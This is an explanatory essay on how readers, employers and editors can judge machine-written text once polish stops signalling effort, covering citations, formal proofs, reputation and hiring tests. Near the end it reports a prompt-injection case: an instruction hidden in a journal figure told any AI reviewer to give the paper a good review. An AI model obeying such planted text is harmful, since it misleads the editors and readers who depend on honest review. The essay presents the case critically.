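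Their *Online Appendix* shows that individual experiments were less consistent than the average suggests. In one with 2,755 participants, disclosure lowered enjoyment but had no significant overall effect on ratings of creativity or quality. In two others, the penalty disappeared or reversed once the researchers controlled for how much effort readers thought had gone into the writing. Readers may reasonably enjoy a poem more if they believe a person worked on it, but a poem can't be wrong in the way a load limit can, so these results shouldn't make anyone more doubtful about the facts in a machine-written manual.

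### Typos on purpose

If readers value signs of human effort, a mistake can become attractive. Nicole Ellison studies online communication at the University of Michigan. In her earlier research on settings such as online dating, people took typos as a sign that the writer was uneducated or didn't care. She now says, according to Hindi, that a typo "maybe signals that you actually do care", because the writer took the time to write without AI. Vermes reports in *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They’re Not AI* that Michael Waters, writing in *The Atlantic*, similarly thinks many people will read a long email if they sense that somebody wrote it line by line.

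Waters's article, excerpted in beSpacific's *The Typo Vibe Shift*, describes job applicants who deliberately put typos in their cover letters to show that they wrote them without AI. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is or whether it gets anyone hired. Wiles and colleagues found that, before ChatGPT, jobseekers with more mistakes in their résumés tended to find less work.

Deliberate typos fail Spence's test for the same reason that easily produced polish does. Suppose seeming human adds 2 to an applicant's payoff and misspelling a word subtracts 0.1, whether he wrote the letter himself or had a model write it. Both kinds of applicant gain 1.9 by adding the mistake, so both add it and the employer learns nothing from it. Some employers still dislike typos, but the risk of annoying them is the same for both kinds of applicant, so it doesn't make typos informative. A chief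 executive can take that risk more easily, since everybody already has other evidence of his ability.

Accidental typos, like the missing capitals at the German furniture shop, can still be informative as long as writers don't know that readers reward them. Even then, a typo is only evidence that a person typed the sentence. An engineer who misspells "girder" may well have written the report himself, but he may still have used figures for the wrong grade of steel.

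### Who pays for false suspicion

In Russell and colleagues' study, the inexperienced readers mistook about half of the articles by professional writers for machine text. This mistake makes readers think less of a newspaper writer, but at a school it may lead to an accusation of cheating.

Even a skilled reader's accusations will often be false when few people use a model. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, and judges them as well as Russell's frequent users did. She will catch about 46 but also accuse 31 honest students, so two in five of her accusations will be false. A teacher who judges as poorly as the inexperienced readers will catch 28 and accuse about 500 honest students. If she is like the Czech participants without feedback, she won't be able to tell from her own certainty which accusations are false.

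Software can make similar mistakes. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words, which are easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 research by Weixin Liang and others in which these detectors often classified non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated.

Non-native speakers also have more reason than most to use a writing aid. If an engineer working in her third language has a model correct her English and says so, some readers will assume the model did the engineering too. If she doesn't disclose the help and somebody recognises the style, she may seem dishonest. She has a reason not to disclose it if readers would mark her down for doing so and can't detect it themselves.

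Cheong and colleagues tested whether readers penalized disclosed AI use more when the author was of a particular race or gender, and found that human readers did not. But everyone in the experiment read the same fluent article, and those in the AI condition also saw an explicit notice that AI had been used. The result therefore doesn't show whom readers suspect when there is no notice.

Constant suspicion is also tiring. In *your ai use is breaking my brain*, a 404 Media journalist complains, "My brain has become the AI police," and describes listening to a familiar podcast about taxes and suddenly feeling that something was off.

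### When suspicion is reasonable

Readers have the most reason for suspicion where machine-written text is both common and unreliable. Altay and Gilardi, who worry about the effect of labels on good journalism, accept that more scepticism may be useful when the surrounding information is poor. ChatGPT's answers were common and unreliable on Stack Overflow when the site banned them.

Online bookshops may be another. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, notes that buyers there can suspect any title, because they have no reliable way to check who wrote it. As an invented example, suppose a shop sells 1,000 guides to edible mushrooms, half of them machine-written, and that 40% of the machine-written guides and 5% of the human ones contain a dangerous mistake. The table shows what two buyers would find if they recognised machine text as well as Russell and colleagues'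 two groups did.

| Buyer | Guides she suspects | Dangerous mistake among suspected guides | Dangerous mistake among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom uses models for writing | 546 | 23% | 22% |
| Often uses models for writing | 480 | 39% | 7% |

The second buyer should act on her suspicions. She loses almost nothing if she mistakenly rejects a good guide, although its author loses a sale. The first buyer gains almost nothing by acting on hers, and would do better to distrust every guide in the shop or buy one from a publisher she knows.

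Readers don't always follow this logic, however. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People trusted the profiles about equally whether they believed that AI or people had written all of them. They trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they saw both kinds together. If they had thought AI profiles were unreliable, they should have distrusted them in both cases. They may instead have been reacting to the contrast between hosts who had written their own profile and hosts who hadn't.

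Readers can also stay suspicious of machine-written text after the reason for suspicion is gone. If the machine-written mushroom guides improved until only 3% contained a dangerous mistake, while the human-written ones stayed at 5%, the second buyer would be slightly safer with the guides she suspects.

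## What can readers go by instead of polish?

A good replacement for polish has to be harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one, and easy for readers to check. Spence applied the first condition to people, but it applies to answers too. The second matters because most readers have little time and even less expertise. If the councillor pays another engineer to redo the bridge calculations, she gets excellent evidence but pays for the same work twice.

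### A display of verified claims

Zhang and colleagues designed a sidebar that shows at a glance how much outside support a text has. It gives an overall verdict such as "high / verified", the number of claims verified (five out of five, say) and the names of some sources.

The researchers tested it on 81 people who said they were not experts in the topics. Each person read three short academic summaries, one each on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary came as plain text, one under a "Made with AI" banner and one with the sidebar. Some summaries were accurate, while others included facts the researchers had invented in the same scholarly style, such as a Hua Dynasty that never existed.

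| What readers saw | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum) | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 (quantum) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | +1.66 |
| Display of verified claims | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum) | +4.15 |

With plain text, readers rated the false summaries slightly higher than the true ones, though chance could easily explain the difference. With the display, they rated the true summaries more than four points higher.

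However, the display was always right, because the researchers set it by hand to show full support for every true text and none for every false one. The experiment therefore shows that readers believe such a display, and they would presumably believe a mistaken one too. If they relied on it as much when it was right only 75% of the time, the gap would shrink to about 2.1 points, and if it was right half the time, there would be no gap. Zhang and colleagues call their result an upper bound.

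The topics also differed between conditions. The only true summary in plain text was about quantum computing, and so was the only false summary under the AI label. Lay readers may find anything about quantum computing a little hard to believe. If that lowered the topic's ratings by one point in every condition, the corrected gaps would be about +0.5 for plain text, +0.7 for the label and +4.7 for the display. The label would then have almost no advantage over plain text, but the display would still have a large one.

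### Can software fill in the display?

A working version needs software to decide which claims have support. Zhang and colleagues built one that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each and examines the top three results. A result's weight is the reputation of its website (1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for Reddit and the like, 0.5 for most others) times the cube of the share of the claim's key words that appear in the preview. A result with half the key words therefore counts for only an eighth as much as a full match. The software also has the model answer the question five times, and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other. The final score is

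D = (1 − P) × tanh((1/5) × Σ S^1.2)

Here S is the total weight of the results for one claim, Σ sums over the claims, and P is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. The function tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1.

The researchers tried this on 200 answers, 41 of which another language model had judged to be wrong. The score's AUC, a measure of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.535, where guessing would give 0.5. The margin of error runs from 0.43 to 0.64, so the score may be no better than guessing. By a rough calculation, a display this unreliable would reduce the 4.15-point gap to about 0.3 points.

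Web support alone did slightly worse than chance (0.47), and consistency between the five answers did best (0.60). Three-quarters of the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which many web pages support. The software might do better with fabrications that no website mentions, such as an invented dynasty.

The formula also adds up support without dividing by the number of claims, so an unsupported claim doesn't lower the score, and a longer answer tends to score higher. A bridge report with thirty well-documented facts and one wrong grade of steel would get nearly full marks. Zhang and colleagues found higher scores on established facts than on recent events (0.79 against 0.64) and concluded that the score reflects how settled a question is. But the answers about established facts were also nearly twice as long.

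Whoever runs the display pays for the searches and the extra answers, and the user waits 17 to 26 seconds. Neither the expense nor the wait seems prohibitive for a question about a bridge, but accuracy is still the obstacle.

### Citations

Many chatbots already cite sources, and a citation can pass both parts of the test. A wrong load limit is unlikely to appear in a published engineering standard, and a reader can check the limit there in a few minutes. But a model can produce plausible references as easily as plausible paragraphs, so citations are good evidence only if somebody looks them up.

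In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation policy and vaccines. References made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them. The effect was not detectably different when the references were broken or invented. People who had links clicked more and spent longer on the page, so the problem wasn't simply that nobody looked. However, the effect reached significance for only three of the nine questions.

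Readers in another experiment were somewhat more alert to irrelevant citations. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. The answers had no citations, one or five relevant links, or links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones.

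Participants could discover that a link was random only by holding the mouse over it to see the address, which they did for 193 of 1,976 cited answers. When they looked at a random link, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation. The two experiments may disagree because a random link, such as one about gardening under an answer about tax, is obviously wrong once somebody sees it, whereas an invented reference usually looks right.

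Users choose similarly in ordinary use. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied people's votes between answers from models that search the web, estimated how strongly different kinds of citations were associated with winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, but we would expect a bigger difference if users had been opening the links.

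Many professional readers don't check references thoroughly either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. In May 2026 the editors of a higher education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or invented. The publisher retracted it in November.

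Checking that a source exists is the easy part, since it takes a search of a library catalogue and a computer can do it for a whole reference list. A recent date is a quick warning sign. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of model-generated citations that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Invented citations were also less likely to reappear when the researchers ran the model again. Models that look things up before answering should do much better.

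A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Those products are now old, but readers checking a citation still have to find the relevant passage and understand it. Writers can make this much easier by giving the page and the exact words.

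Such a citation could even help the councillor find the mistake in the bridge report. If the report has to cite the original drawings for the grade of steel, she can open them and see that the grade is different, without knowing any engineering. The engineer would need an hour to add page numbers, and the councillor ten minutes to do the reading.

### Track record and reputation

Readers can also ask who is responsible for a text. A long record of sound work is hard for a bad engineer to acquire, and easy to check if somebody keeps it and publishes it. But even a good engineer sometimes gets a report wrong, and his record can't show which one. The record's usefulness also depends on what goes into it, and on Freelancer.com reputation was a poor guide to workers' ability.

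A chatbot's record also goes out of date whenever the developer releases a new version. Someone would then have to measure the error rate again, preferably by subject, and the tester or the developer would have to pay for it.

A reader who relies on reputation will tend to favour people who already have one. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and others sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author, but varied which name they saw. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% when they saw only the co-author's name and 48% when they saw no name.

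Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may fall back on the author's pedigree and university. That would hurt many of the people language models have helped. After their first abstract flagged as likely written with a language model, researchers with Asian names who worked in Asia increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the repository. The increase was 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Writing in English had probably taken the first group more time, and they would lose what they gained if editors read only papers from famous universities.

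Favouring famous names can look like good judgement to the editor who does it. Suppose she has time to read 100 of 1,000 submissions. Of the 100 from famous universities, 40 are strong, and of the 900 from elsewhere, 180 are. She will find 40 strong papers if she reads only the famous group, compared with about 22 if she picks at random. That nearly doubles her success rate, but she still misses 180 of the 220 strong papers. This remedy harms unknown authors, and since nobody reads their papers, nobody finds out how good they were.

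Recommendations can help people who have no reputation yet, because someone who has one vouches for them. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler describes an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letter raised their employment by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the letter, because what counts is that the supervisor is willing to stand behind it.

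This is mostly persuasive, because a supervisor who praises a bad worker may lose an employer's trust, and an employer can phone the supervisor to ask about the worker. But although the experiment shows that letters helped those who got them, it doesn't show that employers made better choices, and some of the jobs might otherwise have gone to young people without letters. Supervisors also risk little by overpraising somebody they will never have to recommend again.

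### Formal proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge that tested AI systems on ten research problems the group had solved but not yet published. Several of the machine-written proofs looked credible at first, but experts soon began to doubt them, and Scientific American reported that proper vetting would take days. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also stated that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

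Mathematicians can get around this problem with Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A proof with a wrong step fails the check, however well it reads. Running the check takes almost no effort, and anyone with a computer can repeat it. No other cue in this field comes as close to passing both parts of the test.

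On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

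The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and said it had revised 14 others. A company representative had said that about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The 4,000 attempts are a reason to be careful with the results that have no Lean proof. Suppose a model solves 350 problems, and whoever selects the results for publication mistakenly accepts 2% of the 3,650 failures. That adds 73 wrong results, so 17% of the published ones are wrong even though the selector rejects 98% of the failures. The 350 and the 2% are invented. So it helps readers when a company discloses how many problems it tried.

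A Lean proof also establishes only the statement somebody typed into Lean, which may differ from the original problem. For instance, 3 minus 5 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. An expert still has to check the match, though reading a statement usually takes much less time than reading a proof.

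The check also doesn't show that a result is new. OpenAI had already released ten results in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that Lean had verified every step. Experts who read the paper then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

The October manuscripts also show how little the writing matters to this kind of check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Other mathematicians need to understand a proof to build on it, so bad writing is a good reason not to publish a paper, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the theorem was true.

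The developer does most of the formal checking. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and another 17 hours putting it into Lean and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mathematicians do the rest of the work: they compare statements, trace earlier work and try to understand hundreds of papers that they didn't ask for. An independent panel of mathematicians has asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. Disclosing these would take the companies little effort, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

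Few other subjects can use this remedy. A computer could check every line of the engineer's calculation and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the figure he started with. Someone would still have to find out what the bridge is made of to catch it.

### Asking applicants for something else

Employers, journals and funders can do more than a single reader, because they decide what people have to send them. A supervised test is the most direct replacement for a polished application. In a 2022 review of decades of hiring research, Paul Sackett and others estimated how strongly various hiring methods correlate with job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews (in which every applicant gets the same questions), 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples. It was only 0.19 for unstructured interviews, so meeting people in person isn't enough.

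Those estimates date from before applicants could have a model do the work sample for them. A task completed at home now has the same weakness as a cover letter, and employers can fix this by watching applicants do the task. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one round of in-person interviews. Meeting in person takes staff time and requires applicants to travel, which is hardest on those who live far away or can't take a day off.

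Software may make interviews cheaper. In a 2025 experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel had either a recruiter or an AI voice system interview each applicant. Recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. This suggests that the AI interviews were at least as informative as the recruiters' interviews. But an applicant at home can have a chatbot open during the call, and that will become easier.

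Kessler recommends time as another kind of evidence. An applicant can send hundreds of tailored letters, but he can have coffee with far fewer employees. By Spence's reasoning, an hour spent this way shows that he wants this particular job, because he could have spent it pursuing another. It shows little about his ability, because a weak applicant can spare the hour as easily as a strong one.

Universities have turned to oral exams for the same reason employers have turned to interviews. Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, noticed that students who handed in well-written assignments often couldn't explain them when he asked. In late 2025 he had an AI voice system examine 36 students on their own projects. The exams took about 25 minutes each and cost $15 in total. Seventy per cent of the students agreed that the exam tested what they really understood, and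 83% found it more stressful than a written one. Ipeirotis had no independent measure of their understanding, so the grades may partly reflect how well students cope with being questioned by a machine.

Research funders have limited the number of applications. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has accepted at most six a year from each lead researcher, after finding that AI tools had allowed some people to submit more than 40 in a single round. Each application now uses up one of six places, however little effort the writing takes, so researchers have to choose among their own ideas, which they can probably judge fairly well. But the limit doesn't separate stronger researchers from weaker ones, who will also submit six, and the agency says few people had been submitting more than that.

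arXiv's computer science section announced in October 2025 that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Such papers need no new results, so language models had made them easy to write. The rule saves arXiv's volunteer moderators a lot of work but passes it to journal reviewers, who are also mostly unpaid. Authors have to wait, even if their papers would be useful straight away.

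Some of the sharpest reactions have come from open-source software projects, which volunteers often maintain. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, when many were long, confident and written by AI. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

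In Spence's terms, ending the reward removes the financial benefit of sending a false report. Honest researchers lose their fee too. By April, Stenberg was describing less junk and a flood of reports, many of them good. AI tools had become much better at finding real flaws by then, so ending the reward may have had little to do with the improvement. A project could instead require every report to include a short program that triggers the flaw. Such a program is hard to write for a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer can run it in minutes, though he should use an isolated machine in case the program is malicious.

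Other projects go by personal trust. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that lets a project refuse contributions from anyone a trusted member hasn't vouched for. It takes maintainers little effort but makes contributing harder for newcomers, who must find somebody to vouch for them before anyone looks at their code. Unknown authors face a similar disadvantage when editors go by affiliation.

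### Helping raters to check

Raters who score answers for training can't interview the model, but a developer can give them better evidence than the answer itself. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back up each answer with a quotation from a web page. Raters then judged whether the quotation supported the answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is true. As the researchers pointed out, a supported answer can still be false, because a web page can be wrong. The approach catches invented facts better than it catches popular misconceptions, which also gave Zhang and colleagues' software trouble.

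Raters or software can check code by running it. This takes little effort and the results don't depend on style, but it checks only what the tests cover. In Wen and others' disputed experiment, wrong programs passed simple tests. The developer has to pay a skilled programmer to write thorough tests, but can then use the same tests to score thousands of attempts.

A rubric divides a judgement into specific points. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians helped to write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. One kind of criterion is whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. A language model then checks each answer against its criteria, so the developer pays for physicians' expensive time once per question instead of once per answer. Elegant writing doesn't earn an answer the points for advice it leaves out. But a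 loosely worded criterion can reward a wrong answer. "States a load limit" would give full marks to the wrong limit, whereas "uses the strength of the steel named in the drawings" would not.

Rubrics usually take little work to apply only because a model does the scoring, and a writer can try to influence that model directly. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest AI "reviewer agents" that could check a paper's methods and claims. But according to Retraction Watch, the research sleuth Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a figure in a paper published by a biomechanics journal, which has since retracted it. In tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph, it told any AI reviewer to give the paper "a balanced but ultimately good review". The case shows that someone tried to influence an AI reviewer, but not that the attempt worked.

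All of these aids slow down rating, so a developer on a fixed budget gets fewer ratings. Suppose it can afford either 10,000 quick comparisons, in which raters share a preference for confident-sounding answers, or 1,000 in which they check the facts. Extra comparisons don't cancel out a shared preference, so the smaller set may well be better, especially for questions where a confident mistake would do serious harm.
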